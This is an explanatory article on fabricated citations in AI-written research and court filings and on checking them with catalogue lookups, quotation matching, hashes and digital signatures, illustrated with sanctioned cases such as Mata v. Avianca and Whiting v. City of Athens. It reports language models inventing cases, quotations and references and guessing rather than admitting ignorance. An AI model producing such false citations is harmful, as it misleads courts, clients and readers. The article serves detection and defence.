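# Cryptographically verifiable citation as a check on fabricated sources in AI-written research and legal filings

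## How AI citations go wrong and what a check can prove

Cryptographically verifiable citation lets a reader confirm by calculation, without trusting the writer, that quoted words come unaltered from a particular source. The writer attaches a fingerprint of the source document to the quotation, or a signature from its publisher, or both. This addresses a problem that has become common since people began drafting research papers and legal filings with language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT. These programs can cite cases and articles that do not exist, put invented words in quotation marks, or cite a real work for something it does not contain. Courts had addressed such material in 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, according to a count by the software vendor Vaquill from Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of these decisions.

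Cryptography solves only one part of this problem. An ordinary catalogue search exposes most invented sources, and no calculation on a document's bytes can determine whether a genuine passage supports the claim it is cited for.

### Why a language model writes references to nothing

A language model learns from a large body of text which words tend to follow which. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this training aims for a plausible continuation rather than a true one. References are easy to imitate because their form is so regular. When a user asks for a federal case about an injured airline passenger, the model can write a surname, "v." and the name of an airline, followed by a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports, a page and a year. Each part can be plausible even if no such case exists. The model can't look up a reference while it writes unless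 someone has connected it to a catalogue.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical reason why this would happen even if every training text were accurate. They compare writing valid statements with a simpler task, sorting a mixture of valid and invalid statements into two piles, and prove that the two error rates are linked:

error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

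Sorting right answers from wrong ones is easy when a pattern separates them, as in spelling. Arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model is helped only by having seen them. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has just finished this stage of training should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The first page number of a little-read article seems to be the same kind of fact.

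Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. When they asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, without web search, each gave a different wrong title. Their argument applies to any model fitted to the distribution of language, so they also caution against blaming the errors on writing one word at a time.

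References seem to follow the same pattern as other rare facts. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a study in which models reproduced a reference more accurately the more often the work had been cited, and *PhantomBench* (2026) describes the same tendency for rare concepts in general. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields. Every model's fabrication rate was 12 to 24 percentage points higher when the prompt called for recent work rather than foundational work. Depending on the model, 11.4 to 56.8 percent of references matched no record in three scholarly databases. When Naser asked the same questions without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Most of the ten models were small or have since been replaced by newer versions, so the rates are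 a poor guide to the best assistants of late 2026, though the pattern is probably more durable.

In grounded generation, a model answers from documents that it can search and cite. This makes hallucinations less frequent but does not eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate of such legal research tools at 17 to 33 percent.

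### Five kinds of error

Suppose that two researchers, Okafor and Lind, did publish an article called "Night Shifts and Recall" in 2019, and that it contains this sentence: "Nurses on rotating night shifts recalled fewer words in the morning test, but the difference had disappeared after two days of rest." An AI system writing about sleep could go wrong in these ways:

- Fabricated source: "Okafor and Brandt (2021) found lasting memory loss in nurses", when no such article exists.
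- Real source with wrong details: the reference gives the right title, but the authors as Okafor and Lindgren and the year as 2017.
- False quotation: "Okafor and Lind write that 'night work does permanent harm to memory'", when the article contains no such words.
- Altered or spliced quotation: "Nurses on rotating night shifts recalled fewer words … after two days of rest", in which every word is genuine and the cut reverses the finding.
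- Unsupported citation: "Night work raises the risk of dementia (Okafor and Lind 2019)", when the article never mentions dementia.

In law, a citation can also become unsupported over time. A brief may accurately describe a real decision but cite it for a rule that a higher court has since overruled.

The line between a fabricated source and a real one with wrong details is less clear than the list suggests, because each part of a reference can be wrong independently of the others. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open-weight models write references from memory and checked each field. When asked for fifteen references at a time, the strongest model got the title right in 40.2 percent of cases, the authors in 13.1 percent and the whole reference in 8.0 percent. How many of the rest count as fabricated depends on the definition. *CiteAudit* (2026),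 a benchmark for reference checkers, labels any reference with errors in two or more fields as hallucinated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of the computing education literature, uses the word only for references that contain demonstrably false details and for which repeated manual searches turned up no matching publication. The nurses article with a wrong author and a wrong year would count as hallucinated under the first definition but not the second. Such differences make fabrication rates hard to compare across studies. A workable test is whether a reader can identify one existing work that the reference must have been meant for.

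False quotations are dangerous because they tend to sound right. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces one from a court filing. The filing gave the correct volume and page for *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* and quoted the opinion as holding that a lawyer's duty to supervise "is nondelegable". Those words are not in the opinion, but they resemble principles that the *Zubulake* decisions discuss, so a lawyer who half remembered the case could easily miss the error.

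Of the five errors, the unsupported citation has the most varieties. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort misleading citations of real papers into nine categories. Some are errors of fact: a changed number, a reversed finding, a swapped name, or a standard term turned into nonsense. Spotting others requires understanding the source, as when a citation stretches a finding too far, narrows it too much, or rests on a source that supports only half of the claim or none of it. The ninth category covers the rest. The researchers found published examples of nearly every kind. One paper said earlier studies "recommended" its choice of three focus groups, but the review it cited had only counted how many groups researchers used, from 1 to 96.

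Human authors made this error long before AI. A review of medical journals, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that 25.4 percent of references failed to support the citing statement in some way, and 11.9 percent had major errors. Medical researchers call these "quotation errors", though the citing author may not have quoted anything.

### Four questions in order

Checking a citation has four parts. An existence check looks the reference up in a catalogue or case-law database to establish whether the source exists. A quotation match searches the text of the source for the quoted words. Hashes and signatures are used to check whether the copy of the source is authentic. The last part is a support check, in which a person or a model decides whether the passage supports the claim, which can be done only by judgement.

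The checks come in this order because each depends on the one before. A document must exist before anyone can search its text, and there is little point in judging whether a passage supports a claim if the passage is invented. Later checks also tend to take more work, from a database query at the start to a careful reading at the end. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of how well models back clinical claims with quotations, follows part of the same sequence. It checks whether each claim has a citation, then whether the quotation is verbatim, and only then whether it supports the claim.

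A check also has to establish that the copy of the source is authentic, even though most readers get theirs from a publisher or a court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, opposing counsel and the court questioned the cases cited in a brief. The lawyers who filed it then submitted copies of the opinions, but Charlotin records that ChatGPT had generated those too. A quotation could match such a copy exactly even though the opinion was fake. If a copy turns out to be false, the checker has to find a better one and repeat the match.

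The table sets out which check can in principle catch which error, on the assumption that each check works as intended.

| Error | Existence check | Quotation match | Hash or signature | Support check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source | Yes | Only by failing to find a text to search | Exposes a forged copy, given a trusted hash or key | No text to judge |
| Real source with wrong details | Yes, if it compares every field | No | No | No |
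| False quotation | No | Yes | Only if the publisher's signature extends to excerpts | Perhaps, if the checker reads the source |
| Altered or spliced quotation | No | Yes, if it is strict about changes and cuts | Only if the publisher's signature extends to excerpts | Yes, if the checker reads the surrounding text |
| Unsupported citation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unsupported citation: overruled law | No, unless the database flags later rulings | No | No | Yes, if the checker looks up later rulings |

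Several of these entries depend on how strict the check is. *Verifiable by Construction* accepts quotations that match the source character for character, as well as "normalized" and "elided" ones. Normalizing usually means ignoring trivial differences such as spacing, and eliding means leaving words out. Honest writers often do both, but a tool that allows any elision would pass the spliced sentence about the nurses.

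A citation can also pass an existence check and still be wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a paper on moth pheromones that thousands of unrelated studies cited, one of them for the use of organic materials in electronics. The cause was a fault in the system that resolves DOIs, the permanent identifiers of scholarly articles. An existence check would not catch these errors, because the moth paper and its record were real. Similarly, if a legal brief cites the right case but the wrong page, looking up the case will not reveal the error. Someone has to read the cited page to see that the rule is not there.

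### What a hash and a signature establish

A hash function takes a text of any length and computes from it a short value of fixed length. CS 161's *Cryptographic Hashes*, a chapter of a Berkeley textbook, compares the value to a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same hash, anyone can compute it, and the slightest change to the text gives a completely different one. GIGAcalculator's *SHA-256 Generator* prints the results for a familiar sentence under SHA-256, a hash function in wide use. "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" gives

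`d7a8fbb307d7809469ca9abcb0082e4f8d5651e46d3cdb762d02d0bf37c9e592`

and the same sentence with "the" misspelt as "tha" gives

`77125ec2f977a62aaca3bfbfd0834dd52d1b0cd199764994a4d57edc855d15f4`

If a hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash as a given one. A reader who has the hash of a court opinion can therefore check whether a copy matches the original exactly. A hash function can stop being sound. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under the older function SHA-1. A changed hash also does not show whether someone corrected a typing error or forged a paragraph, because both change the hash just as thoroughly. A structure called a Merkle tree allows hashes to cover parts of a document as well as the whole.

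A hash does not show who computed it. Krzyzanowski (2026), in *Authenticating Messages with Shared Secrets*, points out that an attacker who replaces a file can also replace its hash, because computing one requires no secret. Comparing a file's hash with the original hash is therefore useful only if the reader got the original from a trustworthy place.

A digital signature removes part of that difficulty. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a mathematically related public key. To sign a text, the signer computes its hash and uses the private key to derive a signature from that hash. Anyone can then use the public key to test the signature against the text, but not to create a new signature. If a single word has changed, the hash differs and the test fails. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, a signature provides assurance that the claimed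 signer signed the text and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can present the signature to a third party as evidence, which matters in a dispute over what a document said.

A signature ties a text to a key, but the reader still has to know whose key it is. Someone could have ChatGPT write a judicial opinion and sign it with a newly created key, and the signature would be valid. When the key belongs to a court or a journal, the signature shows who issued the text and that it is unaltered, but not that the text is true or relevant to the claim it is cited for. A journal's signature on a fraudulent study is still valid, as is a court's signature on an opinion that has since been overruled.

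Krzyzanowski gives the example of a software update whose version number is left out of the protected data. An attacker can change the number, and the receiver will accept an intact file under a false description. Citations in a legal brief have the same weakness, because the court's signature on an opinion does not cover the brief's description of what the case decided.

### Measuring how well a check works

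Three figures describe how well a check performs. Suppose it runs over 1,000 citations, of which 100 are bad, and flags 90 of the bad ones along with 45 of the 900 good ones. Its catch rate, the share of bad citations that it flags, is 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. Its false alarm rate, the share of good citations that it flags, is 45 out of 900, or 5 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged citations that are bad, is 90 out of 135, or 67 percent.

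Precision depends on the share of citations that are bad as well as on the check. If a more careful author's 1,000 citations include only 10 bad ones, the same check will flag 9 of those and about 50 good ones, so its precision falls to roughly 15 percent. A reviewer who finds that most flags are mistaken may stop reading them.

In Naser's audit, a model with web access looked for 75 references sampled from those that the database search had classed as fabricated. It found that 8 were real, so the search's precision was at most 89 percent. Calculating the search's false alarm rate would also require knowing how many real references it handled in total. Counting real references as fabricated inflates the audit's fabrication rates, although Naser calls them conservative.

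A stricter check usually catches more and raises more false alarms. Verma changed the page numbers in some citations in court opinions and asked models to spot them. GPT-4o caught 60.6 percent of the altered citations (the recall) and wrongly flagged 34.9 percent of the good ones (the false positive rate). Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5 percent and wrongly flagged 4.1 percent. Recall alone is a poor measure of a check, because a tool that flagged every citation would score 100 percent.

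## What sanctioned court filings contained

Each entry in Damien Charlotin's database covers errors that nobody caught before filing, so they give some idea of what a check has to catch. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 after realising how little data existed on hallucinations in law (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

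Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. He classifies errors as "fabricated", "false quotes", "misrepresented" (the cited source does not support the claim) or "outdated advice" (a later court has overturned the law). He also notes whether the error concerned case law, a legal rule, a scholarly work, or an exhibit or submission from the lawsuit itself.

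Charlotin has no separate category for real sources cited with wrong details, so these can be classed as fabrications. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a 2025 copyright case, an expert witness cited an existing article under a made-up title and attribution, and Charlotin recorded the error as a fabricated attribution and title.

The database held 912 cases in late January 2026, 1,502 on 29 May and 2,334 by 23 November, the latest count Robert gives. In the copy Vaquill downloaded in October, 1,492 of 2,184 cases came from the United States, partly because American court records are easier to search than most.

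### Fifty decisions from January 2026

In late January 2026, the newest fifty entries in Charlotin's list covered decisions dated from 9 to 23 January. People without a lawyer had made 28 of the filings, lawyers 21 and a prosecutor one. Fabricated items appeared in 47 entries, misrepresented sources in 17, false quotations in 10 and overturned law in 2. Many filings had more than one kind of error, and how much each check would have caught depends on which errors occurred together.

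| Errors listed in the entry | Filings | Existence check alone | Existence check and quotation match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated sources only | 26 | Catches every error | Catches every error |
| Fabricated sources and false quotations | 5 | Flags the filing, misses the quotations | Catches every error |
| False quotations only | 2 | Misses the filing | Catches every error |
| Fabricated and misrepresented sources (one filing also cites overturned law) | 14 | Flags the filing, misses the rest | Flags the filing, misses the rest |
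| Fabricated sources, false quotations and misrepresented sources | 2 | Flags the filing, misses the rest | Flags the filing, misses the misrepresentation |
| False quotations, misrepresented source and overturned law | 1 | Misses the filing | Flags the filing, misses the rest |

An existence check alone could therefore have flagged 47 of the 50 filings. Adding a quotation match would have caught the other three. One of these, *Fahey v. Wally's Las Vegas*, contained no invented cases but five false quotations attributed to case law. In another, *Tolbert v. State*, two of the three false quotations were attributed to exhibits or submissions, so checking them would have required the trial record as well as a library of opinions.

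Flagging a filing is much easier than finding every error in it. The existence check would have caught every listed error in only 26 filings (52 percent), and both checks together in 33 (66 percent). In the remaining 17, someone would have had to read the cited source to find all the errors. The entries list 154 errors in total: 92 fabrications, 22 false quotations, 38 misrepresentations and 2 uses of overturned law. The existence check would have caught 60 percent of these, and both checks together 74 percent. The existence check would have done worst on *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration*, where only 3 of the 14 listed errors were invented cases.

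A judge who finds one invented case has reason to distrust the whole brief and read the rest closely. But a lawyer who checks a draft, deletes the one citation the tool flagged and files the rest may still be submitting false quotations and misread cases.

These percentages assume that each check works perfectly, and the count of individual errors is rough. Charlotin lists one fabricated item in an older entry, *Delano Crossing v. County of Wright*, although his description mentions five invented citations. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, one of the fifty, Charlotin's own checking software found the hallucinations, but the court never established whether the brief contained any.

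The nonexistent Wisconsin case in the *Gharavi v. Google* filing came from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, and the judge declined to punish a lawyer for relying on it. Looking the case up again in the same service might have made it appear real.

The sample was also incomplete, since Charlotin adds decisions as he learns of them. A later copy of his list has eight more decisions from 13 to 23 January, plus an apparent duplicate. All eight involve a fabricated item, so adding them leaves the share that an existence check could have flagged at about 95 percent.

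### Why invented cases dominate the record

The share of all bad filings that cite something nonexistent may be lower than 94 percent, because the database includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, and invented cases are the easiest to notice. A law clerk who looks one up and finds nothing can suspect a problem within a minute, while a real case cited for the wrong rule looks normal until somebody reads it alongside the brief.

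A second filter is whether the judge attributes the error to AI. Lawyers misdescribed cases long before they had chatbots, so a judge who finds a misreading has little reason to blame AI unless something else in the brief, such as an invented case, points to it. In the January sample, every filing listed for misrepresentation is also listed for a fabricated source or a false quotation. Entries for misrepresentation alone do exist outside the sample, such as the Ontario case *R. v. Chand*, but they seem to be rare.

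A made-up example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 100 filings cite invented cases and 300 others only misdescribe real ones. If courts notice half of the first group and 2 percent of the second, they will record 50 filings with invented cases and 6 without. Invented cases would then appear in 89 percent of the recorded filings but in 25 percent of all 400. Nobody knows the true detection rates, so the database can't be corrected for this bias.

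There is some evidence that the less obvious errors are common. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes research by the legal AI company Harvey on AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments. The cases they cited were real, and the mistakes could pass for ordinary legal writing.

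For a motion in *USA v. Burke*, a 2025 Florida criminal case, Charlotin lists 13 false quotations from case law, three from scholarly works and several misrepresented sources, but no invented case. A check that the cited sources exist would have passed the whole motion. The lawyer had used Westlaw's AI tools and a version of ChatGPT that searches the web before answering. Tools with access to real documents may replace invented cases with invented quotations, but one motion is thin evidence for that. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) does report a similar remark from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In February 2026, the month it decided *Fletcher v. Experian*, the court said that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

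Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November, according to Robert. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, which is plausible. But some of it may be due to delay, because decisions are still being added to the database after their date. And if newer models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the number of recorded cases will fall faster than the number of bad filings.

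The total alone doesn't show how risky it is to file papers written with AI. That would also require knowing how many people filed such papers and how many of those papers contained errors that went unnoticed. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) compares the 719 cases then on record to a drop in the ocean of American litigation. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many, "all things considered".

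For the same reason, the database cannot show any check's catch rate or false alarm rate. It omits the bad citations that courts missed and has no sample of good citations for measuring false alarms.

### Who files them and what follows

In Vaquill's October count, most of the American entries (885 of 1,492) involve people representing themselves, and 587 involve people with a lawyer. About twenty involve others, mostly judges, expert witnesses and prosecutors. A check that requires a subscription to a commercial legal database therefore doesn't suit many of the people who most need one.

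The number of entries involving lawyers grew from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 as of October. Courts usually didn't establish which tool the lawyer had used. ChatGPT or another GPT model appears in about half of the 117 entries where a tool is named, and roughly 30 to 40 involve a product sold to lawyers, such as the Westlaw tool CoCounsel in *United States v. Farris*.

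Most penalties are modest. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American lawyer entries, and a fine or fee award of more than one dollar in 158. The median amount, counting both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees, was $3,000. In the January sample, 21 of the fifty decisions led to a warning, and only three entries give an amount: $7,000, $500 and 3,000 Israeli shekels.

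A lawyer's conduct after an error is discovered can be penalised more heavily than the error itself. In *Fletcher* and in *Lnu v. Blanche*, both from 2026, the judges wrote that earlier candour might have led to a lighter penalty. The best-known cases show the same pattern.

### Four filings and the checks they needed

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in June 2023 for a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The penalty was $5,000. According to Vaquill, Castel found bad faith because the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements to the court. Looking up the cases in a law library or a free online database before filing would have shown that they didn't exist, and the lawyers would not have gone on to submit fake copies of the opinions.

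In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Joanne Couvrette sued her two brothers for $12 million, claiming that they had tricked their mother into giving up an Oregon winery, according to the ABA Journal. Over five months, her side filed three briefs that together contained 15 citations to nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. *Parade of Horribles* (2026), an article on the Washington State Bar Association blog NWSidebar, gives the same figures. An existence check would have caught the 15 nonexistent cases. Catching the fabricated quotations would have required a quotation match against the text of the cited source, except where the source was also invented.

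Her lawyers then removed the fake cases but left in the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. According to Vaquill, the court held that this was not a correction and called it a cover-up. Neither check would have caught it, because a tool that tests citations can't test one that has been removed. Someone would have had to check what authority each statement of law in the brief rested on.

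Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke dismissed the lawsuit, according to Hoodline's *AI Legal Train Wreck Torches Oregon Winery Feud, Triggers Six-Figure Hit* (2026). The database lists $110,204.38 in monetary sanctions from orders of December 2025 and March 2026, the largest sum in any American entry involving a lawyer. A California lawyer without a licence to practise in Oregon was mainly responsible. A second signature on a brief is supposed to provide some check, but a local lawyer who had joined the case for procedural reasons also had to pay about $14,000 for failing to catch the fake citations, according to Law360's *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky et al*.

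*Whiting v. City of Athens* is more useful for judging automated checks, because the court published an itemised list of what was wrong with the filings. The case grew out of a 2022 fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. Two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, filed briefs in three related appeals before the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan. Bush (2026), writing for the court, listed 27 items in an appendix. The table sorts them by document and counts each item once, although several false quotations were also attached to claims that the cited source did not support.

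| Document | Authority not found as cited | False quotation | Unsupported citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brief, No. 25-5424 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Opening brief, No. 24-5918 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Reply brief, No. 24-5918 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Opening brief, No. 24-5919 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Reply brief, No. 24-5919 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Responses to the court's order to explain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 15 | 9 |

All three missing authorities were in one brief. The other four briefs contained 19 of the 27 errors but would have passed an existence check. The January sample was nearly the reverse, with fabrications making up most of the listed errors. One case isn't enough to show which mix is more typical, but the judges here verified every citation, while many entries in the database probably record only the errors a court noticed first.

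Even two of the three missing authorities could have passed a poor existence check. The lawyers cited *Jones v. Hamilton County* at a volume and page that lead to two unrelated decisions of another court. A decision with that name exists from a different year, so a search by name alone would have found it. The judges could not find the second case, *Berg v. Knox County*, anywhere. The only document on Westlaw that mentioned such a Sixth Circuit decision was the lawyers' own brief, and a careless reader of full-text search results could have taken that mention for confirmation. The third authority was a section of the Tennessee Code that the judges could not find.

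Checking quotations against their sources would have caught far more. Six of the 15 false quotations were the same invented sentence, that losing a case does not make a claim frivolous. The lawyers attributed it each time to *Adcock-Ladd*, a real decision, so one search of that opinion would have exposed all six. They attributed four others to briefs in the same litigation, which a tool that searches only court opinions would not have covered. In one of those briefs, the City of Athens had argued that Whiting "did [not] timely file a response". His lawyers quoted the city as saying that he had not filed any response, and then called the statement a lie.

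The quotation match and the support check can also catch different errors. The lawyers attributed a quotation to a 1976 decision, *Continental Vending*, that supports their point but does not contain the quoted words, so a support check might have passed it. They also cited the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Alvarez* for the proposition that the First Amendment does not protect knowingly false statements. The case exists and the lawyers did not quote from it, so the error could be caught only by reading the main opinion, which rejects the idea that false speech is presumptively unprotected.

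A footnote in the city's brief made the judges suspicious. They ordered Irion and Egli to supply a copy of every authority from Westlaw or LexisNexis with the quoted words highlighted, in effect a manual check that each source existed and that the quotations matched. The two lawyers refused, arguing that the order was void because the court's clerk had signed it. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, the court presumably never learned whether they had used AI.

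The judges ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees for all three appeals, double costs and $15,000 each, and sent the matter to the chief judge for possible discipline. Bush called the list conservative, since it left out typing errors, sloppy citations and anything arguable. He also quoted a California decision, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, for the rule that lawyers must personally read every authority they cite.

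The Supreme Court of Ohio imposed the most severe professional penalty of the four on 24 November 2026, when it indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer. In April 2025, the city of Cleveland asked a federal court to dismiss a security company's lawsuit, and Wilson filed a brief opposing the request. About two weeks later, the city told the court that four of the cases she cited did not exist and that some of her quotations did not appear in the opinions she attributed them to, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The federal judge later found that she had also misrepresented seven real cases.

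The existence check would have caught four errors in Wilson's brief, and the quotation match would have caught the false quotations. The brief also misrepresented seven cases, a larger problem by number of cases, and no lookup could have found this without someone reading them.

When the judge told Wilson to produce the four cases, she submitted 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing she instead offered three cases that came from different years or courts or had slightly different names. A lookup tool that accepts the nearest match could have made the same substitution without flagging it. Wilson then admitted using AI, and the judge ordered her to pay $7,500.

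The suspension rested on more than the AI brief. The disciplinary complaint covered five client matters, and Wilson owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, most of it from a malpractice case over a commercial roof.

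## Checking that the cited source exists

In Naser's audit, automated lookups of scholarly references had a median response time of 1.2 seconds per citation across three catalogues. Interpreting the results is harder because honest authors misspell names and get years wrong, and a convincing fake contains a real title, a real author or a working identifier.

### Looking up a scholarly reference

Most checkers rely on a few free catalogues. Crossref holds the publication records behind most DOIs of scholarly articles. Semantic Scholar is a search service covering more than 200 million papers, and OpenAlex is particularly useful for preprints and open-access work. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, built a checker on the first two that follows the usual steps:

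1. Split the reference into title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and DOI.
2. If there is a DOI, ask Crossref for the record it belongs to.
3. Search Semantic Scholar and Crossref by title, keeping up to five candidates from each.
4. Score every candidate by how closely it resembles the reference.
5. Label the reference "existing", "unresolved" or "fabricated" according to the best score.

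The score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The author part measures the overlap in surnames, and the year part is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the year is off by one, and 0 otherwise. A score of at least 0.85 means "existing", a score from 0.60 up to 0.85 means "unresolved", and a lower score or no candidate means "fabricated".

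Suppose a reference to the imaginary article on night shifts by Okafor and Lind (2019) has the right title and journal but gives the authors as Okafor and Lindgren and the year as 2017. It scores 0.60 + 0.10 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.75, so the checker marks it as unresolved. If a model invents an article by Okafor and Brandt (2021) in another journal, with a title 70 percent similar to the real one, the reference scores 0.42 + 0.10 = 0.52 and the checker marks it as fabricated. But if the model had copied the real title exactly, the title alone would have contributed 0.60, and the checker could not have marked the reference as fabricated, however wrong the rest was.

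Other checkers use slightly different weights, which can change the result. Naser gave the title 60 points out of 100 and the authors and year 20 each, and counted 80 points as a confirmed match. Under that rule, a reference with a real title, the right year and entirely invented authors passes with exactly 80 points.

A working DOI doesn't prove that the cited source exists. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, a study of mental health references written by GPT-4o, found 35 fabricated references among 176. The model supplied DOIs for 33 of the fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs worked but led to unrelated articles. A checker that only tests whether the DOI resolves would have passed all 21, so a checker also has to compare the title and authors in the DOI's record with those in the reference.

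Real works can also fail to match. In Chen and colleagues' study of nine open-weight models, some references looked partly wrong because the model had cited a preprint while OpenAlex listed the published version, or the reverse. Others looked unsupported because OpenAlex had not indexed the work yet. The researchers therefore passed every doubtful reference to a second model with web search. Two experts who reviewed 200 of the final labels agreed with 93 percent of them.

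### Looking up a court decision

An American case citation works like an address. "576 U.S. 644" means page 644 in volume 576 of the United States Reports, where *Obergefell v. Hodges* begins. CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, has a tool that looks up these addresses. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, it searches a database of about 18.1 million citations. A user can submit up to 64,000 characters of text, or about 50 pages, and a program called Eyecite picks out the citations and corrects nonstandard abbreviations. The tool returns one of five codes for each citation:

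- 200: CourtListener has a case at this address.
- 404: The citation has a valid form, but CourtListener has no case there.
- 400: The series of law reports is unknown, as in "33 Umbrella 422".
- 300: More than one case matches. "1 H. 150" could refer to reports from Ohio, Hawaii or New York, and two of the three have a case at that place.
- 429: The request contained more than 250 citations, and the tool did not look this one up.

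Code 200 means only that some case has this address. The tool returns the name of the case it found, and the user still has to compare it with the name in the brief. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example from a model's output, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", where the address belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The false *Jones v. Hamilton County* citation in *Whiting v. City of Athens* also used the address of a different case.

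The tool doesn't cover statutes, law journals or the short forms "id." and "supra", which refer back to an earlier citation. So it would have missed the nonexistent section of the Tennessee Code cited in the *Whiting* briefs.

Code 404 is harder to interpret, because the case may be invented or merely missing from CourtListener. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested how models handle this ambiguity. They took excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and inserted errors into half of them. They also added case summaries written by models. The models being tested could search CourtListener and the web repeatedly before deciding. CourtListener's lookup returned nothing for 132 correct citations in the test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9 percent of these as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0 percent. GPT-5 did better partly because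 it confirmed 40 of the 132 through other searches.

The same agents were good at catching fabricated citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that, in an earlier version of the test, GPT-5 caught every nonexistent citation and 97.1 percent of those with the wrong case name. It also found more than ten typing errors that the human authors had missed. One brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston* at 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659. A lookup should flag that citation, but the flag would not prove fabrication, because the case is real and only one digit is wrong.

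Better coverage would remove much of the ambiguity. In Canada, the free database CanLII holds nearly all court judgments since 2001, and a tribunal in Ontario said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". A simple search on CourtListener isn't enough, because it has more gaps for unpublished decisions, which lawyers often cite by a Westlaw number instead of a volume and page.

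### How accurate the lookups are

Zhao and colleagues ran their checker on 17,443 references that four models had written from memory. The models answered 144 research questions under five sets of instructions, such as a request for a survey of the literature or a limit on publication years. Under every set of instructions, the checker labelled at most 47.5 percent of each model's references as existing. When the researchers asked for recent work only, the share for Claude Sonnet fell from 38.1 to 11.9 percent. Nearly all the references had years within the requested range, so checking their form alone would not have revealed the problem.

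The researchers then looked up 100 of the references by hand, using Google Scholar and the computer science bibliography DBLP.

| Checker's label | Existing by hand | Unresolved by hand | Fabricated by hand | Precision of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Unresolved | 4 | 15 | 16 | 0.43 |
| Fabricated | 2 | 2 | 29 | 0.88 |

No fabricated reference in the sample was labelled "existing". The unresolved references are harder to handle, because nearly half of them were fabricated. Flagging only the references labelled "fabricated" catches 29 of the 45 fakes (64 percent) and wrongly flags 2 of the 37 real works (5 percent). Flagging the unresolved references too would catch all 45 fakes but wrongly flag 6 real works (16 percent). These rates are rough, because the sample contained similar numbers of references with each label, whereas unresolved references were the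 largest group in most of the full results.

Naser's web-search validation had similar results. It found all 75 sampled references that had confirmed matches and 71 of the 75 that scored just below the threshold. A clear match therefore seems to be good evidence that a source exists, but a failed match is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

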